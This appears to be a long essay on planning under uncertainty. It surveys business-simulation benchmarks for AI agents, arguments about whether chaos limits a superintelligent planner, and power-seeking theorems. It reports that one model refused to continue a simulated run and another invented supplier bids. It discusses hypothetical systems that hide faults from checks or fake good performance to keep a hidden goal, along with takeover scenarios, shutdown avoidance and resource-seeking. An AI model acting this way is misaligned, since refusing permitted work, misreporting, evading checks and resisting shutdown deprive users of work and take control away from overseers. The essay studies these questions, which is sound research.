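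They also gave the planner the simulator in place of its learned model, so it had almost no prediction errors to correct. It still solved more tasks when it replanned at every step (60) than when it replanned every four steps (42). The benefit of replanning in this system therefore comes more from searching again with a horizon that has moved forward than from correcting the model's mistakes.

To test whether the timing of replanning mattered, the researchers compared each of four rules for when to replan with two controls. The first control replanned as often as the rule did, but at random moments. The second followed the schedule the rule had produced on a different task, so it kept the rule's pattern over time but did not respond to what was happening in the current task. Some rules beat random timing at some settings, but none was clearly better than its own schedule from another task.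 The rules tended to replan early in a task, when most successes are decided, and the reused schedules did too.

One of these rules works like a simpler version of *AdaReP* with a fixed tolerance for drift. The result doesn't contradict the savings Cheng and colleagues measured on a different robot and model, but they did not test their method against borrowed schedules. A robot that opens a door may gain more from good timing than one that pushes a block, because the door's sensitivity changes so much during the task.

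Replanning also failed to compensate for a change in the physics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues made the simulated table more slippery, so the block kept sliding after each push. The robot still observed the block and replanned at every step, but with mild changes in slipperiness it solved only 4 to 23 of the 64 tasks, depending on the size of the change. A planner with the correct physics solved 44 to 56.

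## AI agents that run simulated companies for hundreds of days

A robot arm that replans at every step sees the result of its last movement almost at once, but a company manager has to spend money first and may wait months to learn whether the decision was right. In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI agents can do this kind of work by putting them in charge of simulated companies, running the simulations for months or years of simulated time, and measuring how much money was left. These agents are large language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running code or changing a price.

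Simulations help show how to act when forecasts are no longer reliable, because researchers can run the same company many times and know everything the agent cannot see. The agents often fail. If nobody could have forecast what happened, even an excellent manager would have lost money, and the company needs larger reserves. If the agent had the information it needed but used it badly or lost track of its own plan, the company needs a better manager.

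### A software company in a changing market

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash left after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Each simulated week, the agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers, using 34 tools that it calls from its own code.

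The agent cannot see how satisfied its customers are, how much they would pay or how good the product has to be. It has to infer these from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. The 26 groups of customers have different needs, and some stay unknown until the agent pays for market research. Competitors raise the quality that customers expect, tastes drift, and the economy grows and shrinks. The agent pays for advertising or research immediately, but any income from it arrives weeks later.

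Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows some of the results.

| Who ran the company | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, no AI | – | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
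| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |

These figures come from the July revision of the paper. The June scores, reported in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, were much higher: $47.2 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. In that version, Fable 5 refused to continue one run, and Opus 4.8 handled some of Fable 5's requests in the other two. With only three runs per model, a single score is weak evidence of how a model would do next time.

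The simple rule makes no forecasts. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas an agent gets one attempt at a company it has never seen.

### Forecasting a few weeks at a time

The strongest agents wrote their own forecasting programs. On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 grouped customers by when they joined and their plan, then measured the share of each group that cancelled at that week's renewals, which ranged from 3% to 100%. It applied these shares to the customers due to renew the next week and predicted income of about $142,000, or about $90,000 in a bad case.

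On day 469, Fable 5 modelled its last five weeks, including payment dates and computing costs. It expected to finish with about $12.60 million if 85% of customers renewed and $12.65 million if 90% did. If only 40% renewed in the first of those weeks, it planned to cut its costs sharply. In that case it would lose only about $129,000 that week.

Both programs started from the latest measurements and forecast one to five weeks ahead. The agents then wrote new forecasts as results came in, which is a slow version of receding-horizon control.

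Chen and colleagues also asked each agent every week to forecast its own cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. The comparison doesn't show how much skill the forecasts had, because it includes no simple reference forecast, such as cash continuing to fall at its current rate. It also covers only one lead time, so it can't show how far ahead any agent could predict with skill. A young company's cash depends largely on its own spending, so a bad forecast may only mean that the agent didn't know what it was going to do.

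### A lender that has to survive a recession

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a longer horizon with a simulator called EnterpriseArena. For 132 months, the agent is the chief financial officer of a consumer lending company that starts with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for new capital, or do nothing. The economy follows a path taken from historical data with the dates removed, and includes a recession that the agent isn't told about.

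The agent has to ask for money long before it needs it, because a request may fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount after a delay of one to six months. Suppose, for illustration, that the company makes one request a month, each succeeds half the time, and it accepts at most a 5% chance that they all fail. It then has to allow for five requests, which would all fail about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The fifth goes out four months after the first and may take six months to pay, so the company needs ten months' worth of cash when it starts asking. If a recession cuts the chance of success to 20%, it has to allow for 14 requests and needs 19 months' worth.

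Han and colleagues found that only 16% of model runs survived all 132 months, and 5 of the 11 models had no surviving runs. Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, also ran the company with the same tools, and both survived. The table compares the professionals with the best model and two that did badly. A bankrupt run scores zero.

| | Human experts | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.4 |
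|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that survived | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Average score | $152 million | $79 million | $16 million | 0 |
| Months spent closing the books | 94% | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Months with no action | 2% | 58% | 95% | 99% |
| Capital raised | $207 million | $92 million | $26 million | $2 million |

GPT-5.4 studied the company at the start and then did almost nothing until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B used its forecasting tools heavily but never closed the books. One of those tools projects cash from assumptions the agent supplies. In the run that Han and colleagues examined, the agent kept entering its optimistic initial plan and did not try to raise money until its cash was nearly gone. A controller that replans without measuring the current state would fail in much the same way.

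Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The experts had built up their cash to a peak of more than $150 million in the first 20 months, while conditions were good. Han and colleagues say that the experts anticipated the downturn, but the experts may not have needed to predict its date. A lender can expect at least one recession in eleven years from the base rate alone, and an expert who raised money whenever it was easy would have been ready.

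The two experts used different methods. The reported average and spread of their debt imply that one borrowed about $150 million and the other borrowed nothing, raising equity instead. Both reconciled regularly and raised funds early. But two people are a small sample, and they may have had an advantage. Han and colleagues describe them in the same terms as the two experts who checked the simulator's output. If they were the same people, they had already seen how the company's finances tend to develop.

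### Failures when nothing was random

To separate the two explanations, it helps to split an agent's shortfall into two parts:

shortfall = (best result in hindsight − best result possible with the visible information) + (best result possible with the visible information − agent's result).

The first bracket is the loss caused by an unforecastable future, and the second is the loss caused by the agent's own mistakes, either in planning or in following a good plan. Nobody knows the best possible result in a complicated simulation, but if a strategy that uses only the visible information beats the agent, the second bracket is at least as large as the margin between them.

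Another way to study mistakes is to remove chance. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a simulated startup with $200,000 and eight employees for one year. The company earns money by completing tasks for clients before a deadline. No random events occur, so the same actions always lead to the same result. About a third of clients are dishonest, and their tasks turn out to need at least three times the advertised work, but the agent cannot see which clients these are.

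Of the 12 models, only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 ended with more than $1 million on average, and seven ended with less than they started with. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to failing to spot dishonest clients. An agent can't avoid being cheated at first, but the company has only six clients, and the agent can look up its record with each one at any time. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 tasks from dishonest clients, and all 12 failed.

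Agents also missed deadlines when they could have calculated in advance that the work would be late. They have figures for how much work a task needs and how fast each employee works. A team that can finish a task in 50 hours will meet a deadline 63 hours away. If the team works on two such tasks at once, each takes 100 hours and both miss the deadline. In 7 of 11 models, poor staffing of this sort caused a substantial share of the failed tasks.

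In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the correct formula for checking deadlines in its notes, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. It averaged about seven tasks at once over the run, and 41% of its failed tasks would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. This may be partly because He and colleagues advised every agent to run several tasks at once where possible. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of cash left, then took a task from a client whose tasks had always failed.

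The agents could see only their last 20 turns and a page of their own notes. The three best models used these notes more than most of the others did, and Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. Even so, Opus once accepted a task from a client on its own blacklist. When He and colleagues varied how much history four of the models could see, three did best with 30 turns, and all four got worse with longer histories.

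*FM-Bench*, a test without randomness in which agents manage a football club for 20 simulated years, gave a similar result. According to a summary of *FM-Bench* (2026), careful note-keeping predicted an agent's success, while the model's size and price did not. None of the 15 models learned the hidden prices in the player market from repeated feedback. The agents could have found out these prices, so better forecasts of chance events would not have helped them.

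### How much of the future the agents could have known

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uncertainty and measures how much of it an agent could have removed. It gives agents $80,000 to run a shop that buys from suppliers in one country and sells in others. A run covers only 30 simulated days, but agents must buy stock before they know what will sell, while tariffs, prices and demand change.

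The 15 models ended with average net worths between $21,000 and $188,000, and 51% of all runs lost money. A strategy that the researchers wrote using only information the agents could see ended with $436,000, so the best model could in principle have ended with at least $248,000 more. The researchers had built the market, which must have helped them write a good strategy, so a newcomer might not do as well with the same information.

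The agents could have discovered much of what looked uncertain to them. Pan and colleagues report that a ranking of opportunities based on public signals correlated at 0.97 with the true, hidden ranking. They also changed one part of a strategy at a time. Choosing stock from this evidence added $63,600 to the final result, compared with the better of two careless policies. Setting prices from full costs, which needs hardly any forecasting, added $50,300. Checking rumours about coming market events before acting on them added only $6,600.

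Some failures had little to do with forecasting. The worst model, MiniMax M2.5, lost about $59,000 on average and paid about $52,000 in fines for selling without the required permits, although the permit rules were available to it from the start. In one run, it also priced 98 of 142 orders below the cost of getting the goods to the buyer because its program set one price for every country, even though the model had noted that costs differed.

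Several results from CEO-Bench fit either explanation. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors, Sonnet 4.6 did much better, but competitors make the market harder to satisfy as well as harder to predict. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model ended with more than $1 million. The agents may also fail at short horizons, or 50 days may be too few for early spending to pay off.

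The differences between a model's runs are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed, which keeps chance events largely the same, so the agent's own choices probably caused most of the difference. But small early choices can have large effects later, and the agent may have had no way to tell which ones would lead to bankruptcy.

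Changing the software around the model gave clearer evidence of poor execution. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside standard coding assistants instead of their own simple program, both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned much less. The market was no harder to forecast, so the lower earnings must have come from how the agents worked.

These results suggest that the agents' own mistakes account for a large part of the failures in YC-Bench and Business Arena, and probably in EnterpriseArena. Their share of the failures in CEO-Bench is unknown. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent could earn at most roughly $2.2 billion there, far above every score, but their estimate uses hidden customer properties that no agent can see.

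### Reserves, small trials and regular reviews

Some behaviour that worked in these simulations resembles what reservoir operators and flood planners do. The experts in EnterpriseArena held far more cash than they needed in a normal month, and so did Qwen3.5-9B, the only model that survived most of its runs. A reserve helps whenever a recession comes, so the company doesn't need to predict its date.

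But caution alone was not enough. In CEO-Bench, the three models that never went bankrupt finished with 37% or less of their starting money even in their best runs. NovaMind can't ask investors for more cash, so the reserve shrinks if an agent only tries to protect it. Business Arena charges $200 a day in overheads, or 7.5% of the starting capital over a run, so waiting does harm there, as it does when an official delays an evacuation.

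The better agents in Business Arena bought stock in stages, using the income from early sales to buy more of what sold. Over the 30 days, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about twice its starting capital this way, while Qwen 3.7 Max spent only 22% and missed most of the opportunity. Agents could also partly reverse a mistaken purchase by selling slow stock at a loss. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash by day 19 and about $90,000 in stock. It sold off slow stock, stopped advertising and reset its prices, and the shop kept trading.

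Regular reviews also seem to have helped, if the agent used them to change something. The experts closed their books almost every month. Fable 5 kept revising its strategy late into its best CEO-Bench run, while Opus 4.8, which became passive once it had built up some cash, made a fifth as much. Gemini 3 Flash acted as regularly in YC-Bench, but it repeated the same four commands every turn and never adapted. Nearly all of this evidence compares different models, and a more capable model may both keep better records and make better decisions for other reasons. Pan and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence for the practices they cover, because they held the rest of the strategy fixed.

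### Scores of newer models

These four simulations have no published scores for Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the bankruptcy rates cover only models released up to the summer of 2026. Newer models may do much better. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench 2, a year-long simulation of a vending machine business with dishonest suppliers and other disruptions (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). It ended with $11,182 on average, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), but it invented supplier bids. Chen and colleagues say that the original Vending-Bench let models build profits fairly steadily, whereas CEO-Bench requires large investments that pay back much later.

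The newest models still fail more than half of the 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which lists pass rates of 46% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 43% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can check the outcomes of these tasks, so the pass rates are better evidence of whether an agent can carry out a long piece of work than of how it handles a market it cannot predict.

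## Whether chaos limits a superintelligent planner

Many of the AI agents in the simulated companies failed because of their own mistakes, which better models will make less often. But even a planner that made no mistakes could not fully forecast the future. Some writers argue that chaos therefore limits what even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could achieve by planning. Whether they are right matters for AI risk because in many scenarios where people lose control of AI, the AI out-plans them over years.

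### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger made the simplest version of the argument in 2023, in a calculation about pinball for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In his simplified game, the player tries to keep a frictionless ball bouncing among three round disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 cm, and the gaps between disks are L = 5 cm.

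Suppose the ball is off its intended path by a small distance e. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by an extra angle of at least e/R. The bounce doubles this, so the actual and intended paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2e/R to each other. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error has grown to at least

e × 2L ÷ R = 5e.

After 12 bounces the error is at least 5¹², or about 244 million, times its original size. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Better equipment cannot remove the limit, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position much more precisely than an atom's width makes its speed less certain.

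More intelligence doesn't help, because the geometry is easy and the player lacks precise information about the starting position. By the horizon formula, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and one who is a hundred times more precise can predict about six.

Chaos does limit how far ahead anyone can predict a pinball's path, but that limit has little effect on how well they can play. As Heninger notes, professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, then hit it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Their scores would hardly change whether the ball's path could be predicted for 6 bounces or 120. Heninger still concludes that chaos limits a player's abilities, but that is true only for someone who has to leave the ball among the disks and cannot touch it.

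Critics also object that the wider argument would rule out good planning by people. It holds that no superintelligence could plan well, because planning requires prediction and chaotic systems, which are common, prevent it. The same reasoning implies that people can't plan well, yet they build bridges and run companies. Showing that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better than people requires a further premise, that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. This is hard to defend while they keep finding more. For example, ECMWF's useful weather forecasts gained three days of range in thirty years.

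### Whether intelligence pays less at long range

A narrower version of the argument avoids this objection. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science, but argue that its advantage will be smallest in long-term strategy.

They distinguish AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. A system with short-term goals produces things people can judge on their merits straight away, such as a bridge design or a program that passes its tests. A system with long-term goals pursues a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over a decade.

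Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control to powerful AI systems with long-term goals only if those systems were far more useful than short-term ones in several important fields, because people will have short-term AI on their side. They picture a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

Their main reason for thinking the first firm could compete is that even the best forecasts lose skill at long lead times, so extra intelligence helps a forecaster less and less. A strategy that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves loses value in the same way.

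They also argue that long-term systems are harder to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The system reaches the reward in 60% of attempts if the task has 10 steps, but in only 0.6% if it has 100. This obstacle looks smaller now than in 2022, because developers train models on much longer tasks, often ones that give feedback along the way or that software can check automatically.

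The essay's most concrete evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

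The data support only weak conclusions, though, because companies select leaders for several qualities at once. Suppose they hire people whose overall ability for the job is three standard deviations above average, and that this ability has a correlation ρ with test scores. If both follow bell curves, the average executive will score 3ρ standard deviations above the mean, so the Swedish figure implies a ρ of about 0.28. Someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would then be 2.8 standard deviations above average as an executive, about as good as the people companies hire now. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds so far outside the human range, but the low average score is compatible with large returns to intelligence.

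The simulated companies are a rough test of an AI chief executive. No model beat the best simple rule in CEO-Bench. Most model runs went bankrupt in EnterpriseArena, while the two finance professionals survived. But so many of these failures came from avoidable mistakes that they are weak evidence of how much a better planner could gain.

### How far ahead people have foreseen political events

If skill helps less at longer horizons, experts should gradually lose their advantage over other people. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, tested this with forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked forecasters for the probability that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes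 to national borders, including secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The base-rate forecast gives every country the same probability, the share of cases in which a change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this forecast is a hard reference to beat.

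| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had skill of about 0.5 relative to the base rate. They assigned an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. Their lead over the other forecasters was as large at 25 years as at 10. On borders, expertise made no difference at any lead time, and by 25 years everyone's skill had fallen to about 0.1. In this study, the value of expertise depended more on the subject than on the lead time.

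*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that the experts did better because nuclear proliferation is a technical subject on which a well-informed outsider will miss important facts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that the experts outperformed others at every probability threshold for raising the alarm. By the cost-loss rule, their forecasts could therefore have helped both people with cheap precautions and people with expensive ones.

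These results come from small samples, with 13 respondents in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear changes. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. In Tetlock's larger project, experts forecasting the next few years had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

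A good record can also depend on a disaster not happening. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war. If there had been one, their Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

Technology forecasts also become less accurate at longer horizons. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. These percentages do not measure skill, because they are not compared with a simple reference forecast. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are also hard to score.

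One of Tetlock's results fits the idea that sophisticated methods help less at longer horizons. The researchers combined many people's forecasts using either a simple average or a statistical method that weighs how far each person has moved from the base rate. The statistical method did best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25 years.

The clearest evidence of how AI's predictive skill changes with lead time comes from weather forecasting. AI models do very well up to about ten days ahead but barely beat the base rate for rainfall three or four weeks ahead. In this field, the advantage of better methods shrinks near the horizon, as Barak and Edelman predict.

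It takes years to compare AI with human forecasters on politics and economics at long lead times. Researchers have had only a few weeks to check the forecasts of a model released in November 2026 against events. They can test the model on older questions instead, but its training data may include the answers. Researchers will therefore always have the least evidence about the newest models at the lead times that matter for long-term strategy.

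### Short-range skills in the service of long-range goals

Even if no planner can predict far ahead, a system with long-term goals might not need to. Critics of the essay argue that most long-term planning is short-term thinking about long-term questions. A manager who chooses a five-year strategy spends a few weeks gathering facts, comparing options and writing a plan. An AI system trained only to predict the next word learns a good deal about how companies grow and governments fall, because its training texts describe these events.

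A system could also pursue a distant goal by making short plans in the fields where it is strongest, such as breaking into computer networks. In the simulated robot tasks, a planner with a five-step rollout succeeded far more often when it had nearby subgoals. An AI agent that could choose good subgoals for itself would have the same advantage.

Barak and Edelman expect people to defend themselves with their own short-term AI, which could, for example, help them produce much more software that is mathematically proven secure. Critics reply that people would then depend on this defensive AI, and that if developers have failed to give the attacking system safe goals, they may have failed with the defensive AI too. The defence is strongest where people can check the defensive AI's work without trusting it, as they can with a proof.

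The critics' other main argument is that short-term training may produce long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software and scores it on how the software performs in its first hour of use. The system may learn to hide faults from the checks. If the company finds a fault weeks later and trains the system against hiding it, the system may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them only where nobody will look later. In the second case, the system has learned to take account of events weeks ahead. Each round of late discovery and retraining could lengthen that period.

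Alternatively, a system might acquire a long-term goal early in training and then perform well on every short task, because poor performance would lead its developers to change the goal. Its scores alone would not let them distinguish it from a system that only wanted to do the task.

Defenders of the essay answer that companies would have a strong reason to find hidden faults, because the faults would cost them money. They add that a few systems with unwanted long-term goals would not prove their opponents' case if equally capable systems without such goals were available. Both sides treat these mechanisms as plausible but unproven. If the mechanisms are real, limits on forecasting would make an AI system's long-term plans less reliable without preventing it from having long-term goals.

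### Steering a chaotic system

The strongest reason to doubt that chaos protects anyone from a superintelligent planner is that small deliberate pushes grow in a chaotic system just as measurement errors do. The sensitivity that spoils forecasts therefore also makes the system easy to influence.

*Controlling Chaos* (1990), by Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke, describes a way to control a chaotic system with small adjustments. Such a system has many patterns that it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it, but small disturbances grow and drive it away from them. It still passes close to each pattern from time to time. The controller waits until the system comes near a chosen pattern, then repeatedly measures how far off it is and changes a setting slightly so that the next step brings it back.

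A standard example is the equation

next x = r × x × (1 − x),

which ecologists have used as a simple model of an animal population, with x as a share of the largest possible size. With r = 4, the values jump around chaotically between 0 and 1, and small errors double at each step on average. But x = 0.75 repeats itself, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. If x is off by a small amount d, the next value is off by −2d. Raising r by a small amount q adds 0.1875q to the next value, so the controller can cancel the deviation by setting

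q = 2d ÷ 0.1875 ≈ 10.7d.

A controller that can change r by at most 0.1, or 2.5%, can correct deviations from 0.75 of up to 0.0094. Without control, x comes that close to 0.75 about once in 73 steps, so the controller has to wait. If it could change r by only a tenth as much, it would have to wait about ten times as long.

Now suppose that each measurement of x may be off by 0.0001. A forecaster with these measurements loses track of the system after about ten steps, when the error has grown to 0.1. A controller with the same measurements can keep x within about 0.0002 of the target indefinitely, because it measures again before the error has grown. Anyone can then forecast that x will be about 0.75 a thousand steps ahead.

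The method fails if the controller is too slow. If each measurement arrives six steps late, an error of 0.0001 can grow to 0.0128 by the time the correction takes effect, which is more than the controller can cancel. The controller also needs a good model of the system near the target, but not elsewhere. Small adjustments can hold the system only in patterns it already has. Keeping x at 0.6 instead would take a large, permanent change in r.

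Engineers had used the same sensitivity in space before 1990. In 1978 NASA launched ISEE-3, a spacecraft for studying the solar wind, into an orbit around a point 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun. The orbit was unstable, and small deviations doubled about every 16 days. In 1982 a team under Robert Farquhar began to move the spacecraft away with small engine burns, using fuel left over from its main mission. Five passes of the Moon, the last about 120 km above the surface, then sent it towards the comet Giacobini-Zinner. In September 1985 it flew through the comet's tail and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

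### When a small push can be aimed

Navigators could do this with a spacecraft, but nobody can do it with a hurricane. Let p be the size of a push and e the uncertainty about the system's present state. If both grow at the same rate λ, then after a time t the push has changed the outcome by p × exp(λt), and the uncertainty has grown to e × exp(λt). The ratio between them is still

p ÷ e,

however long the agent waits. A push has a predictable effect only if it is larger than the agent's uncertainty about the present.

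Navigators can aim a burn very precisely because radio tracking can measure a spacecraft's speed to within about a millimetre per second, and its engines can change that speed by metres per second. Lorenz pointed out in his 1972 talk that if a butterfly's wingbeat could cause a tornado, it could equally well prevent one. But a wingbeat is far smaller than the errors in any map of the weather, so nobody could know which wingbeat would do which.

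Better measurement helps a controller much more than a forecaster. Making measurements ten times more precise adds only a fixed amount of time to the prediction horizon, but it also makes the smallest push an agent can aim ten times smaller. A superintelligence with better instruments might therefore predict only slightly further ahead than people and still steer with much smaller pushes. The pinball calculation leaves this out because its player does nothing after launching the ball.

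The table compares the ways of dealing with chaos, using pinball as the example.

| Approach | In pinball | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Work out the ball's path among the disks | A precise starting position | After 12 bounces at most |
| Control | Correct a steel ball after every bounce, for example with a magnet | A model of the next bounce, and fast measurement and action | When corrections come too late or are smaller than the measurement error |
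| Avoid | Catch the ball and send it up a safe ramp | A predictable route to the goal | When every route passes through the disks |

People can forecast a hurricane's track, and they could avoid much of the damage by not building on exposed coasts, but they cannot steer the storm.

Societies are much harder to steer than spacecraft, because corrections such as a central bank's interest rate changes work slowly and people anticipate them. When planners compete, one may undo another's small, well-timed push. Any advantage would then depend on who measures and reacts faster, and software can do both much faster than people.

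Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore most convincing where a planner must act through elections, wars or markets, and where each decision takes months to show results. It is much less reassuring about computer networks, factories and power grids. Engineers design these to behave predictably, so a planner that works through them rarely has to forecast anything chaotic.

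## Why an agent that cannot see far ahead may gather options and resources

An agent that cannot tell what it will need in five years can still collect money, computing power or influence now and decide later how to use them. This could be true of an AI system even if poor forecasts weaken its long-term strategy, as Barak and Edelman expect. Some researchers worry that AI systems with almost any goal would gather resources this way at people's expense.

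### What a choice is worth before the payoffs are known

Officials facing a hurricane gain by delaying a single decision. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a more general case, in which a person first picks a set of options and later picks one item from it. Someone who books a restaurant for next month does this, without knowing what they will want to eat. Kreps assumed that a set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and allowed two sets together to be strictly better than either alone. The economist Sadowski writes the resulting value of a set A as

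V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max over x in A of u_s(x),

where s is one of the tastes the person might turn out to have, μ(s) is its weight, which works like a probability, and u_s(x) is how much a person with that taste would value item x.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and can't come back. The first room leads to one outcome and the second to three. Each outcome has a payoff between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the agent sees the payoffs only after entering, when it can pick the best one. The expected best of n such payoffs is n ÷ (n + 1), so the first room is worth 0.5 and the second 0.75. The agent should give up as much as 0.25 in payoff to enter the second room, even though every outcome has the same average payoff.

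That gain depends entirely on learning the payoffs in time. If the agent must pick blindly, both rooms are worth 0.5. If it has a probability q of seeing the payoffs before it picks, the second room is worth 0.5 + 0.25q. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) generalizes this link by relating the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and uses it to explain why people hold cash and put off investments they cannot undo.

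### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies a related problem, in which an observer does not know an agent's goals. It uses Markov decision processes without fixing the reward function, which sets the reward in each state. It examines which actions would be best for most reward functions the agent might have.

They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

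power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent gets by following the best plan from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If the agent can stay in any outcome forever, the entrances to the two rooms have powers of 0.5 and 0.75, the same as before.

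The theorems rest on a symmetry. Turner and colleagues call one set of options larger than another if it contains a copy of the other, meaning that the outcomes can be relabelled so that everything the agent can do in the smaller set is also possible in the larger one. If a reward function makes the one-outcome room the better choice, swapping the reward for that room's outcome with the reward for one of the three outcomes in the other room makes the other room better. Each reward function under which the small room is better therefore has a partner under which the large room is better, so the small room cannot be better under a majority of reward functions.

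There are 24 ways to assign four different payoffs to the four outcomes. The highest payoff is in the small room in 6 of them and in the large room in the other 18, so a patient agent prefers the large room in 75% of cases.

Patience matters because the agent benefits from the extra options only later. Suppose each entrance also has a random reward, which the agent collects before moving on to an outcome and staying there. With γ = 0 the agent compares only the entrance rewards and chooses the large room half the time. It chooses the large room 67.5% of the time with γ = 0.5 and almost 75% of the time with γ = 0.9.

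Turner and colleagues apply the result to shutdown, which they model as a state the agent can never leave. If a patient agent could settle in any of 999 other states, shutdown would be its best choice in only one case in 1,000. In their Pac-Man example, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

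### What a short prediction horizon changes

The agent in these theorems can predict without difficulty because it knows its own rewards and how its actions change the world, and only the observer is uncertain. An agent whose favourite outcome is in the small room goes straight there, as one in four does in the example.

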